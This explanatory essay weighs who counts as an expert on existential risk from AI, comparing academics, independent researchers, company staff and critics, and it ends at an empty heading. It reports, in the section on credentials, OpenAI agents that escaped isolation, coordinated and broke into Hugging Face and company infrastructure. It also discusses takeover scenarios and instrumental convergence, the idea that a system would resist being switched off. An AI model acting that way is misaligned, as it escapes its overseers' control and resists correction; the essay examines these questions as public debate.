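# Who counts as an expert on existential risk from AI: academics, independent researchers, company staff and critics

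## What the dispute is about and who takes part

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the chance that AI causes human extinction or a comparably severe and permanent loss of human control over the future. AI researchers disagree widely about how large that chance is. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, lists estimates from well-known people. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, puts the probability at 99.9%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, puts it above 95%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, says 10–20%, and Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton, says less than 0.01%.

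Newspapers call all of these people AI experts. Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk is more than nine thousand times LeCun's, and someone outside the field has no obvious way to tell whose judgment is more reliable. Some people would go by academic standing, others would ignore job titles and judge the arguments, and others would listen first to the people who build the systems. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and a leading critic of the AI industry, rejects the forecasts themselves.

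### What a P(doom) figure measures

Researchers call a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe their P(doom). The term began as shorthand on internet forums. It still has no agreed definition, and there is no standard method for estimating it, so two people with the same beliefs can give different figures. Grey and Segerie point out that each figure is a personal judgement about how fast AI will develop, how hard it will be to make advanced systems pursue the goals people intend (the problem of "alignment"), and how well institutions will respond.

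Grey and Segerie use "catastrophic" for harm that reaches roughly a tenth of the world's population but leaves room for recovery. They reserve "existential" for harm from which humanity never recovers its potential, including extinction and a permanent totalitarian regime. Someone who counts only extinction will give a lower probability. Their list includes a 46% estimate from Paul Christiano, a safety researcher formerly at OpenAI. That was his probability, in 2023, that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the probability of an outright takeover by AI systems at roughly 20%.

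The date attached to an estimate matters as much. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10% "within the next decade", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. A 10% chance by 2036 is much more alarming than a 10% chance with no time limit, but many of the figures people cite have no date.

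A risk estimate also depends on what the speaker assumes. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, has a conditional title that leaves open whether anyone will build it. Suppose two researchers both believe there is a 50% chance of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) this century, and a 40% chance of catastrophe if it arrives. One reports the conditional figure, 40%, while the other multiplies the two probabilities and reports 20%. If a journalist then asks about the risk by 2035, and both researchers see only a 10% chance of superintelligence by then, the answer drops to about 4%, though neither has changed their mind.

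Hinton said in 2024 that his own impression was that the risk was above 50%, but that he lowered his estimate to 10–20% after allowing for what other people think. Because his published figure already gives a lot of weight to people who disagree with him, averaging it with their estimates may count some opinions twice.

Still, Yudkowsky's 95% and LeCun's 0.01% reflect a real disagreement as well as different definitions. If the estimates differed only because Yudkowsky's assumes that superintelligence is built, LeCun would have to put the chance of anyone ever building it at about one in ten thousand. He presumably doesn't, since his own research aims at human-level machine intelligence.

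### Employers and opinions

Part of the quarrel over whose view deserves weight is about where people work. An academic researcher is someone whose main post is at a university, whatever they think about the risk. A company researcher works for a firm that develops AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. An independent researcher works on AI outside both, at a nonprofit, on grants or unpaid. (The word means independent of universities and AI companies. Most such people still depend on donors.)

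Academics, independent researchers and company staff each include well-known people on both sides of the dispute, so we can't infer people's opinions from their jobs or assume that professors are calm and outsiders alarmed.

| Main post | Treats the risk as serious | Thinks it negligible, or rejects the forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| University | Yoshua Bengio, Université de Montréal: 20% | Emily Bender, University of Washington: objects to how the debate decides who is an expert |
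| Neither university nor AI company | Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI: above 95% | Timnit Gebru, Distributed AI Research Institute: calls the claims overblown |
| AI company | Evan Hubinger, Anthropic: above 10% within a decade | Yann LeCun, chief AI scientist at Meta when he gave his figure: below 0.01% |

The right-hand column mixes two attitudes. LeCun accepts the question and gives a very low probability. Gebru, in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), treats talk of extinction as a distraction from faulty products and companies' efforts to escape liability. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, quotes a related complaint from Bender, a linguist, about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Neither objection amounts to an estimate of 0.01%.

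Gebru and Yudkowsky are both independent researchers, but they hold opposing views on existential risk. Yudkowsky works at the institute he founded. Gebru directs the Distributed AI Research Institute, which she set up after losing her job at Google in 2020, and which Time describes as doing interdisciplinary research of a kind rare at big technology companies. Their shared status is awkward for anyone who wants a rule about credentials, because requiring a university post would exclude them both, while accepting independent researchers would include them both.

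Yudkowsky and Gebru differ partly in what they study. Yudkowsky works in AI safety, which is research on preventing serious harm from AI. In this debate, that mostly means harm from advanced systems that escape human control. Gebru works in AI ethics, which is research on the harms of AI in use, such as discrimination, labour exploitation and concentrated power.

Some people fit more than one row. LeCun held a chair at New York University for years while working at Meta, and Hinton worked at Google until 2023. Six names can show only that no cell is empty, and counting the people in each would take a survey.

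### Contributory and interactional expertise

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists of science Collins and Evans (2002) proposed a better guide to what somebody knows than a job title. They wanted to say who should contribute to technical decisions in which the public has a stake, at a time when many of their colleagues doubted that experts could be distinguished from other people. They defined contributory expertise as enough knowledge to do research in a field, and interactional expertise as enough to discuss the field competently with its researchers without doing the research. Harry Collins himself was the model for the interactional expert. He had spent years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, and a book review in American Scientist describes him as able to "talk the talk" without being able to "walk the walk".

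In AI, Ilya Sutskever clearly has contributory expertise, since he co-founded OpenAI and helped develop its GPT models. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has written about machine intelligence for decades but has not built any, plausibly has interactional expertise.

Neither kind requires a certificate. Collins and Evans give an example from the sociologist Brian Wynne, about sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after fallout from Chernobyl contaminated their hills. The farmers knew how their sheep lived and how rainwater behaved on the hills, and they had kept sheep beside a nuclear plant for decades. In some respects they knew more than the government scientists, who were reluctant to take their advice. Collins and Evans count the farmers as full contributory experts and think the right advice would have combined what both groups knew.

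Collins and Evans also argue that, outside their own specialism, scientists have no more technical authority than any other citizen. By that standard, neither a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks nor a professorship in linguistics qualifies someone to forecast human extinction. In a later summary, they describe their theory as an argument against both excessive reliance on science and unrestrained suspicion of experts.

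But before asking who is good at a field, one has to decide whether the field is relevant at all, and Collins and Evans say openly that they have almost nothing to offer on that choice. They exclude even an astrologer who has mastered a difficult skill over forty years of practice, by appeal to what Western science accepts. Much of the dispute about AI is over this choice. Yudkowsky has worked on forecasting AI catastrophe for longer than almost anyone alive, but if such forecasting is closer to astrology than to a real field of study, his experience does not count as expertise, and Hinton's 10–20% estimate is no better founded than Yudkowsky's forecasts.

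### Estimating, criticising and deciding

People who ask whether somebody should "weigh in" on existential risk often fail to distinguish three roles that require different kinds of competence: estimating the probability of a catastrophe, criticising the basis of such estimates, and deciding what to do about them.

Anyone estimating the risk needs to know how AI systems work, how they are likely to improve, and how they could cause a catastrophe, such as through a virus or an attack on computer networks. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* relays a complaint from Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, that most insiders who predict extinction know very little about the areas from which they expect it to come. A good estimator is also well calibrated, so that events they give a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. Superforecasters,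 generalists with an unusually accurate record, have demonstrated this on short-run questions, but nobody can demonstrate it on human extinction.

Criticising an estimate of the risk takes less knowledge than making one. To show that a number rests on guesswork, a critic has to understand how people arrive at it and what evidence would support it, but doesn't have to offer another number. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* makes this kind of criticism when it argues that a percentage makes a guess about the distant effects of AI look like mathematics. If that is right, it counts equally against LeCun's 0.01%. A critic who succeeds has shown that nobody knows the probability, but has not shown that it is low.

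Deciding what to do about AI risk is a political task. Collins and Evans separate technical advice from the rights of the people a decision affects, and in their scheme scientists take part both as specialists and as ordinary citizens. They also stress that governments usually have to act before researchers agree. Decision-makers don't need their own P(doom), but they do need to judge their advisers. Collins and Evans suggest that a layperson can check whether a claim is consistent, whether its author has been unreliable before, and whether the claim looks suspiciously self-serving.

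Gebru has only a limited claim to expertise in estimating the risk, since she offers no probability and her research on how AI systems fail bears on only part of the question. Her claim as a critic is strong because judging what companies say about their systems is close to her own field, and not having a university post doesn't weaken it. She has the same right as everyone else to a say in what should be done.

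Hubinger knows from the inside how far alignment research has got. When he says that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to align superintelligence, as International Business Times reports, he is speaking about his own job. But supporting his figure of 10% takes much more than that knowledge. He is also badly placed to be an independent critic of such figures, since he has just given one. As a citizen, he has the same say as Gebru in the decision itself.

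### How the argument became public

In the 2000s, much of the sustained work on AI as a threat to human survival came from outside universities. Yudkowsky founded the organisation that became MIRI in 2000, and the discussion took place largely in online forums, where the term P(doom) seems to have first appeared in 2009. Bostrom, then at Oxford, was one of the academic exceptions. He had been writing about existential risks since 2002, and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a far larger audience.

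By 2023 prominent academics and company leaders were saying similar things. In March Elon Musk and many others signed an open letter asking for a pause in AI development. On 30 May hundreds of business leaders and academics signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, as Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) reported. In the single-sentence statement, published by the San Francisco nonprofit, the signatories asked the world to make preventing human extinction by AI "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

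Hinton and Bengio signed, and so did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organisers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, and no leader of Meta, LeCun's employer at the time, had signed. The Center labels 28 of the leading signatories it displays as AI scientists. Fourteen of them list a university or public research institute, eleven list a company, and David Silver lists both Google DeepMind and University College London. Only two list neither: Albert Efimov, of the Russian Association of Artificial Intelligence, and the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks. The Center chose whom to display, so these counts don't describe the full list of signatories. Even so, after May 2023 it was no longer fair to say that only outsiders held the worry.

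The statement is much weaker evidence about the size of the risk. It contains no probability, date or policy, so someone who puts the risk at 2% could sign it as honestly as someone who puts it at 95%.

The dispute intensified again in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger publicly agreed that the danger was real. Critics such as Gebru and Ball replied that the industry was promoting the story, and Big Technology complained that the public was hearing only two opinions: that AI has a good chance of killing everyone, and that the warnings are marketing.

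## The case for giving academic researchers more weight

The journalist Jesse Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, sympathises with anyone trying to follow the dispute over AI risk, since there are clever people on both sides. Telling ordinary readers to judge the arguments for themselves doesn't help much. They would have to learn a good deal of machine learning to check whether today's training methods could produce a system that hides its real goals, and then virology to check whether that system could design a plague.

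Most people have to decide whom to believe without being able to judge the claims for themselves. They fall back on everyday judgements about people, which the Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy*, a guide for policymakers, calls "social expertise". The case for favouring academics begins with the argument that, if laypeople must go by outward signs of reliability, universities supply more of those signs than blogs, nonprofits or companies do, and the signs are harder to fake.

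### Goldman's five signs

The standard list of signs comes from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001). A layperson faced with two experts who disagree can look at their arguments, whether other experts agree with them, how credentialing bodies and other judges of expertise rate them, their interests and biases, and their track records. The Australian guide recommends nearly the same checks.

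Goldman doesn't assume that laypeople can follow the arguments, but anyone can notice whether a speaker answers the other side's objections. Some arguments are also simple enough for laypeople to check. Yampolskiy, the Louisville professor with the 99.9% estimate, has argued that full control of AI is impossible because a system ordered to "Disobey!" breaks the order whatever it does. Readers with no training in computing can see that this is a puzzle about contradictory orders, and that people who want a controllable machine can avoid giving them.

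Academics mostly argue in writing, for specialists, where quick wit helps less than it does in a public debate. When the psychologist Steven Pinker turned down a public debate on AI risk in 2026, he complained that such events reward clever put-downs and depend on who is in the audience. His challenger agreed that they are a bad way to find the truth.

Goldman argues that agreement among experts is weak evidence unless they formed their opinions at least partly independently. If a thousand followers simply repeat what their guru believes, their agreement adds nothing to his opinion. This favours academics somewhat, because they work in hundreds of departments with different sponsors, whereas many of the people who first worried about AI read the same few forums. But academics also read one another, and Hinton's published estimate is already adjusted for what other people think.

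MacDonald makes the argument from credentials in its most basic form in *Do AI experts think of AI as an existential threat to humanity?* His blog post is about a small online poll in which eight of ten AI specialists called an existential threat unlikely or extremely unlikely. He ranks people on both sides by how often other researchers cite them and by their h-index. (A researcher with an h-index of 40 has written 40 papers with at least 40 citations each.) He adds to the list LeCun, who has an h-index of 140, and Yudkowsky, whose h-index of 13 he considers typical of a middling professor.

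The ranking omits Hinton and Bengio, who have even more citations than LeCun. Including them would put two people who are worried about existential risk at the top. Lower down, Yampolskiy (h-index 44) was nearly certain of the danger, while Alan Bundy (h-index 45) thought it unlikely.

A high h-index didn't guarantee good reasons either. Yingxu Wang, whose h-index of 67 was the highest in the poll, answered "extremely unlikely", arguing that professionally designed AI systems are constrained by a layer of operating software they can't modify. In July 2026, as Singal recounts, a swarm of OpenAI agents that the company meant to keep isolated from one another found a way to coordinate. They broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and into OpenAI's own infrastructure. The incident was far less serious than human extinction, but it was the sort of failure Wang expected professional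 design to prevent.

Academic researchers seem to have fewer conflicts of interest. Company staff often own shares in their employer and nonprofit staff depend on donors, while a professor with a permanent post has less to lose by annoying companies or donors. But professors also take company grants and found companies. In *Living with Ignorance*, the philosopher Guerrero (2016) considers what laypeople should do when all the experts may be biased, or when outsiders can't tell which ones are, and he suspects that this is our usual situation.

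Goldman's hopes for track records rest on cases like an eclipse, where a layperson who can't follow the astronomer's calculation can still see whether the sun disappears on the day. Nobody can check a forecast of extinction that way and then use the result. That leaves people's records on related questions, which each side has used against the other. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says that the predictions of "doomers" (people who think an AI catastrophe likely) have been wrong "nearly without exception". The passage Marcus quotes contains no tally of predictions to support this sweeping verdict.

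### Peer review and tenure

Before publishing a paper, a journal editor sends it to specialists, usually anonymous, who have no reason to be lenient. They can insist that the author answer an objection or drop a claim. After publication, rivals who doubt the result can try to repeat the work. A university can dismiss a tenured professor only for serious cause, so the professor can publish things that a sponsor dislikes.

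A hostile referee could have improved Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but it came out as a trade book, and trade publishers don't make authors answer referees. Yudkowsky and Soares offer a "best wild guess" that a superintelligent system would need less than a week to "crack the secrets of DNA", after which it could design new forms of life. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* objects that they wildly overestimate how far and how fast AI would transform the physical world. A molecular biologist reviewing the manuscript would presumably have asked how the system could learn what a new genome does without growing anything and waiting for the result, and they might have had an answer.

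David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, criticizes effective altruism more broadly. The movement tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has funded much of the research on existential risk. On his blog, Reflective Altruism, Thorstad objects that its writers base important claims on reports and forum posts that no independent referee has examined, and that they defer too readily to a few prominent people. Any particular report may still be correct, but a layperson who sees it cited in twenty footnotes can't easily tell whether anyone checked it or whether twenty authors simply repeated it.

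Peer review is a weaker check than its reputation suggests, though, because referees read a paper but rarely rerun its experiments. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, repeated 100 peer-reviewed psychology experiments and got the original result in fewer than half.

Forecasts of extinction are even harder to check, since there is no experiment to repeat. Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at the research institute RAND, says in *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) that every such forecast contains "critical untestable assumptions", and he would rather call them prophecies. A referee can catch an error in the biology or the statistics but can't certify that the probability of extinction is 20%, or that it is below 0.01%.

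For existential risk, peer review is most useful on the intermediate steps, such as whether a model deceived its testers in an experiment or whether a proposed weapon would work. Readers have good reason to trust academics' published work on those steps. That reason doesn't extend to the same academics' P(doom) figures, which haven't been peer reviewed and are usually given in interviews and on social media.

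### Epistemic trespassing

In a 2019 paper, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne gave the name "epistemic trespassing" to experts' habit of passing judgement in fields where they have no expertise. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry and later promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer. Trespassers tend to be confident, because they are used to being right and don't know enough about the new field to notice their mistakes.

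Ballantyne doesn't think everyone should stay in their own field. He points out that some questions are "hybridized", meaning that answering them takes evidence and methods from several fields. Whether AI will cause human extinction is one of these, so almost everyone who answers it is trespassing on someone else's field. He mostly advises people in that position to be less sure of themselves.

The 2026 dispute between Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander is a good test of this argument. Pinker is a Harvard professor who studies language and the mind. Alexander is a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which, in one version, an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In September, Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), where he praised Alexander warmly but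 maintained that most doom scenarios are "preposterous". Alexander replied less warmly in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026). In his second answer, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction at between one in five and one in three.

Each camp had for years accused the other of arguing outside its expertise. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reproduces Pinker's complaint that the discussions are "unmoored from evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology, real AI, sociology" and other fields. A reader who commented on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* complained that Pinker kept joining the argument without learning its basic concepts. The reader's main example was instrumental convergence, the idea that a system with almost any goal has reason to gather resources and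 to stop people from switching it off. Pinker had mocked the notion that an intelligent tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination", but if instrumental convergence is right, a tool would have reason to do these things without any such desire.

That is a fair criticism of Pinker's argument, but his being a psychologist can't fully explain it. In the poll MacDonald describes, Scott Fahlman, a computer scientist who works on AI, argued, much as Pinker does, that humans evolved a desire to dominate and machines have no such history. Fahlman also thought that the last thing AI needed was regulation by "people with no real knowledge of AI". Although he had that knowledge, he still left out the argument that the other side considers central.

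Much of the 2026 exchange is about intelligence. Pinker holds that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander answers that newer language models beat older ones at almost everything at once. He adds that psychologists have found a similar general factor behind the mental abilities of people, citing Pinker's own writing, and even of rats. This part of the dispute is closer to Pinker's field than to Alexander's, which gives a layperson some reason to lean towards Pinker. That reason is limited because findings about people and rats may not apply to software, and neither man is trained to judge whether they do.

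Alexander was better than Pinker at predicting whether language models would keep improving, a question outside both men's fields. Alexander recalls that in 2022, Marcus had shown that the models of the day couldn't work out how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and then one more. Alexander predicted that later versions would stop making such mistakes, and Pinker doubted it. GPT-4 could answer the trophy question correctly. Alexander chose these examples, but Pinker seems to accept the main point. According to IT之家's Chinese news report *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, Pinker admits in his letter that he underestimated how capable the models would become and how reckless companies would be in releasing them.

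A strict credential test would exclude both Pinker and Alexander, since neither trained in machine learning or forecasting. A looser test, requiring only a university chair in a related subject, would admit Pinker and exclude Alexander, and journalists seem to use something like it. The Times' *Steven Pinker* (2025) explains the demand for his views on AI by his expertise in cognitive science and linguistics. An editor who applied the looser test in 2022 would have asked Pinker rather than Alexander how far language models would get, and Pinker's answer was the worse of the two. But one exchange is a tiny sample, and being right about trophies is very weak evidence for a one-in-five chance of extinction.

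### Knowledge of plagues and wars

In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) complains that people who predict extinction know little about how it would happen, which also amounts to accusing them of speaking outside their expertise. He accepts that Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, can testify to what people inside the AI companies think, but he sees less reason to credit those people with "broad expertise about how the world works". He says doomers are in effect imagining a war between humans and machines, and that they know nothing about war.

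In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, compares making a new pathogen to building a Lego model without instructions. The order of the steps and the temperature matter, and one misplaced piece ruins everything. He adds that if it were easy, designing drugs would be easy too. Blueprints for chemical weapons are already on the internet, and he thinks the weapons stay rare because of laws and controls on supplies.

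Herbert Lin of Stanford University, who sits on the security board of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, says "precious few AI people" know anything about nuclear weapons. Heidy Khlaaf, who worked on safety engineering at OpenAI before becoming the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, points out that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear plants, needed someone to carry it in on a USB drive.

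Vermeer and his RAND colleagues have studied in more depth whether nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or deliberate manipulation of the climate could cause human extinction. The Los Angeles Times commentary reports that they could not rule out any of these routes. But every route depended on human action, and anyone who attempted it would have to overcome "significant constraints".

Soares thinks this misses the point. In the CNN report that Scripps News carried, he says he worries about an AI capable enough to build its own weapons from almost nothing, by methods people can't foresee, rather than one that steals existing weapons. A chess beginner can likewise be sure of losing to a grandmaster without being able to predict any of the grandmaster's moves.

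The chess comparison explains why a missing mechanism doesn't refute the forecast, but people trust the grandmaster because they have watched grandmasters beat beginners thousands of times, on a board where the pieces are already in place. Nobody has watched a superintelligence build a weapons programme from nothing, and chess has no equivalent of the practical obstacles Xing describes. Xing himself calls the appeal to an unfathomable intelligence "handwaving", fine for a conversation but inadequate for making law. If the method is beyond human imagination, nobody's knowledge, including a microbiologist's, can count for or against the forecast.

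Marcus's point doesn't particularly favour academics. Xing is worth hearing on pathogens because he has studied microbiology, and a machine-learning professor who hasn't is no better placed than Coxon. Vermeer and Khlaaf are both well placed, and they work at nonprofits. Marcus himself is a cognitive scientist, so war is outside his field.

### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Credentials help least when the most distinguished researchers disagree. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September 2026 that a risk estimate above 10% was "not unreasonable", as Ball reports. Bengio is about as worried, while LeCun thinks the danger is negligible. Academic standing can't show which of them to trust, since they won the same prize for the same work, and a two-to-one split is weak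 evidence for the majority view.

Goldman's other signs don't help laypeople much. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander argues for the worried side and notes that Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about the technology, while LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion. LeCun's company is a reason to discount his view a little, but he was dismissing the danger well before he had it. Hinton was at Google for about ten years, so Alexander is generous in counting him among the experts without ties to a big firm.

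A career in machine learning also doesn't include any training in estimating the probability of events that have never happened. Whether AI specialists forecast better than other people should be judged by their results.

Much of the most advanced work also no longer happens at universities. Singal notes that eight researchers at Google wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models. In September 2026 OpenAI decided, for safety reasons, not to release its latest model, and most professors can't examine an unreleased model. Academics may have to rely on what companies choose to publish about what the newest systems can do.

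### What defenders of academic authority can reply

Defenders can accept that credentials don't settle the dispute among the three laureates and still use them as a filter. A layperson who listens only to people with a research record in some relevant field will still hear Hinton and LeCun disagree, but will avoid many people who know nothing. When people this well qualified disagree this much, a reader shouldn't be very confident of any figure. The filter also removes some people who turn out to be right, as it would have removed Alexander in 2022.

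A second reply is that universities employ more than computer scientists. If the question of extinction spans several fields, no single person can answer it, and a university has microbiologists, arms-control scholars and statisticians who can work on it together. Other institutions, such as RAND, can also assemble such a team, but few AI companies or small nonprofits have experts in so many fields. This is probably the best argument for giving academics more weight, though it supports groups of academics working together and offers little support for a professor speaking alone.

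Defenders also argue that academics do work on AI safety. Stuart Russell set up a centre for it at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016. In 2023, Stanford researchers published direct preference optimization, a simpler way to train a model on people's choices between possible answers, which Meta used in training its Llama 3 models. Yampolskiy, in the answer MacDonald reprints, mentioned hundreds of papers a year on AI safety and security, but didn't say how many came from universities.

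Gavin Leech argued in a 2020 post on the Effective Altruism Forum that the academic contribution to AI safety was large and that effective altruists had underrated it. He wrote that their own safety research was small compared with even a single academic subfield, and that much academic work on making present-day systems reliable would also help with more advanced ones. The apparent size of the contribution depends on the second claim, because someone who counts only research aimed at preventing a takeover by superintelligent machines will find far fewer academics than someone who counts all work on reliability.

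None of this safety research, inside or outside universities, has yet produced a way to control a superintelligent system. Marcus makes this criticism of the doomers, whose funding he estimates at perhaps close to a billion dollars, but it applies to professors as well. If academics deserve more weight because they do safety research, then someone at a nonprofit who does the same research deserves the same weight.

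## The case for judging independent researchers by their arguments and work

Some defenders of independent researchers think it shouldn't matter where anyone works, because an argument is sound or unsound whoever makes it. They add that universities ignored the risk from advanced AI for years and left the subject to people outside academia. They also doubt that training today's models teaches anyone to reason about systems that don't exist yet.

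### Argument and authority

In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines that Arthur hears one surprising claim about rocks from Barry, a famous geologist, and another from Charles, a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record. Arthur sensibly believes Barry and doubts Charles. Then both give full technical arguments that are equally good, with references that check out. If Arthur can understand the arguments, Barry's fame should now count for very little.

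Yudkowsky explains why with an example from probability. Suppose a sprinkler runs for a tenth of the night, and the pavement is slippery for 90% of the time it runs. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows the sprinkler is on should say 90%, and finding out that it is also night changes nothing, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler. In the same way, he argues, a true claim tends to have good arguments behind it, and experts believe it because of those arguments. An expert's belief is a clue that the arguments exist, and a reader who already has them no longer needs the clue:

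P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

The equation holds only if the expert knows nothing relevant that the reader hasn't seen, which Yudkowsky admits never quite happens. Good experts are more likely to know about counter-evidence, and judging a step in an argument can depend on intuitions that take decades to acquire. If he and the physicist E. T. Jaynes made the same statement about probability, Yudkowsky would trust Jaynes slightly more than himself. But because "algebra trumps authority", he also found a small error in one of Jaynes's books.

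In the comments, the economist Robin Hanson objected that people rarely publish full technical cases, and that what they do publish is often a small fraction of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, though he still thought people generally rely on authority too much. He made an exception for global warming, arguing that so many observations bear on it that people who try to check the evidence for themselves will do even worse than people who try to pick an authority.

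Existential risk from AI looks more like global warming than algebra, since judging it takes some knowledge of machine learning, biology and politics. Yudkowsky's own exception therefore implies that most people should choose an authority on it. He could answer that there were almost no specialists on AI catastrophe to defer to when he began, whereas climate science has many.

### Yudkowsky's standing as a researcher

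Yudkowsky dropped out of middle school because of poor health and did not attend high school or college. He founded the forum LessWrong in 2009 and wrote hundreds of essays on reasoning and AI. When he set up what became MIRI in 2000, hardly any university department would have hired someone to study how a superintelligent machine might go wrong, so his lack of an academic post then is poor evidence about the quality of his work.

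Academics have since taken up some of Eliezer Yudkowsky's work. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a standard undergraduate textbook, presents his proposal that designers should build in a desire not to harm humans from the start, while expecting their design to have flaws and the machine to change as it learns. Nick Bostrom drew on his work in *Superintelligence* and wrote a handbook chapter on the ethics of AI with him. In 2015 Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and colleagues presented a workshop paper on "corrigibility", which means that a system lets people correct it or shut it down. Researchers at Berkeley, including Russell, later built on that paper with a mathematical model of when a robot would let a person switch it off.

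Yudkowsky's confidence has been much less influential. Russell and Norvig object that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself to superintelligence, may be impossible if there are firm limits on how efficiently any algorithm can solve problems. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that in the early 2000s nobody should have been very confident of such a rapid rise, because the arguments for it had significant gaps. Hinton and Bengio, who are among the most worried academics, give probabilities far below Yudkowsky's 95%. He has a good record of finding questions that other researchers later thought worth studying, which is a much stronger reason to read him than to adopt his probability.

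*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* became a New York Times bestseller in 2025. Its publisher advertised it with praise from well-known people, including Ben Bernanke, the economist and former US Federal Reserve chair. Bernanke has no special knowledge of AI, so citing his praise was a weak appeal to authority.

The critical reviews were closer to what Yudkowsky asks for. Adam Becker, a science writer with a doctorate in astrophysics, complained in The Atlantic that the book doesn't make a scientific case for its claims. Understanding AI's review criticized the book's assumptions about how fast an AI could change the physical world. Both objections would still apply if a professor had written the book. MacDonald's point about Yudkowsky's h-index of 13 is different, because nobody can tell from an h-index whether a superintelligence could master DNA in a week.

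### Reasoning about systems that don't exist yet

People who train models know a great deal about why a particular model fails. But forecasts of existential risk are about what a far more capable system would do, and Yudkowsky's defenders say that predicting this requires careful reasoning about goals and incentives, which an engineer may never have practised.

Researchers who accept that the risk is real have criticized this kind of reasoning. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the California research nonprofit FAR AI, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety specialists between March 2023 and February 2024. Nine of them thought the field had relied too much on theoretical arguments, in particular those in Yudkowsky's essays and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

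Jamie Bernardi said early writers on AI risk had pictured an AI that would reason its way to general intelligence from first principles, whereas progress has come from training on enormous amounts of data. He suggested that if such a system seeks power, it may have learned to do so from human writing. Alex Turner criticised Bostrom's warning that training an AI with rewards makes it pursue the reward itself. Turner said this may happen in some systems but isn't a basic property of the method. These are mistakes about how training works, so knowing how to train models does seem to help with predicting future ones.

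Hubinger, of Anthropic, defended MIRI's older theoretical work in his interview. He said theory was the best anyone could do when there were no capable general-purpose models to experiment on. He thinks the best work now is all empirical. If he is right, the case for reasoning without experiments was much stronger in 2010 than it is today, and independent researchers who want to keep up need access to models.

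### Review outside journals

Independent researchers mostly publish first, on a forum or their own website, and rely on readers instead of referees to find the mistakes.

Forum comments can change an author's mind quickly. After readers responded to *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, its author listed changes he would make. One was to add caveats to an example or drop it, because two commenters had shown him a more favourable way to read Yudkowsky's argument. LessWrong also holds an annual review, in which users reconsider posts from an earlier year and vote on which have held up.

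Other authors invite reviews. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a long report on power-seeking AI for the funder Open Philanthropy in 2021, later published written reviews of it by people who disagreed sharply with one another. The reviewers included Soares and the Vanderbilt philosopher Thorstad, who complains that effective altruists rely on unrefereed reports. Readers of a journal article rarely see its referees' reports.

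Some projects pay their critics. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, offered bounties to people who found errors in its work and ran a contest for rival scenarios.

### titotal's critique of AI 2027

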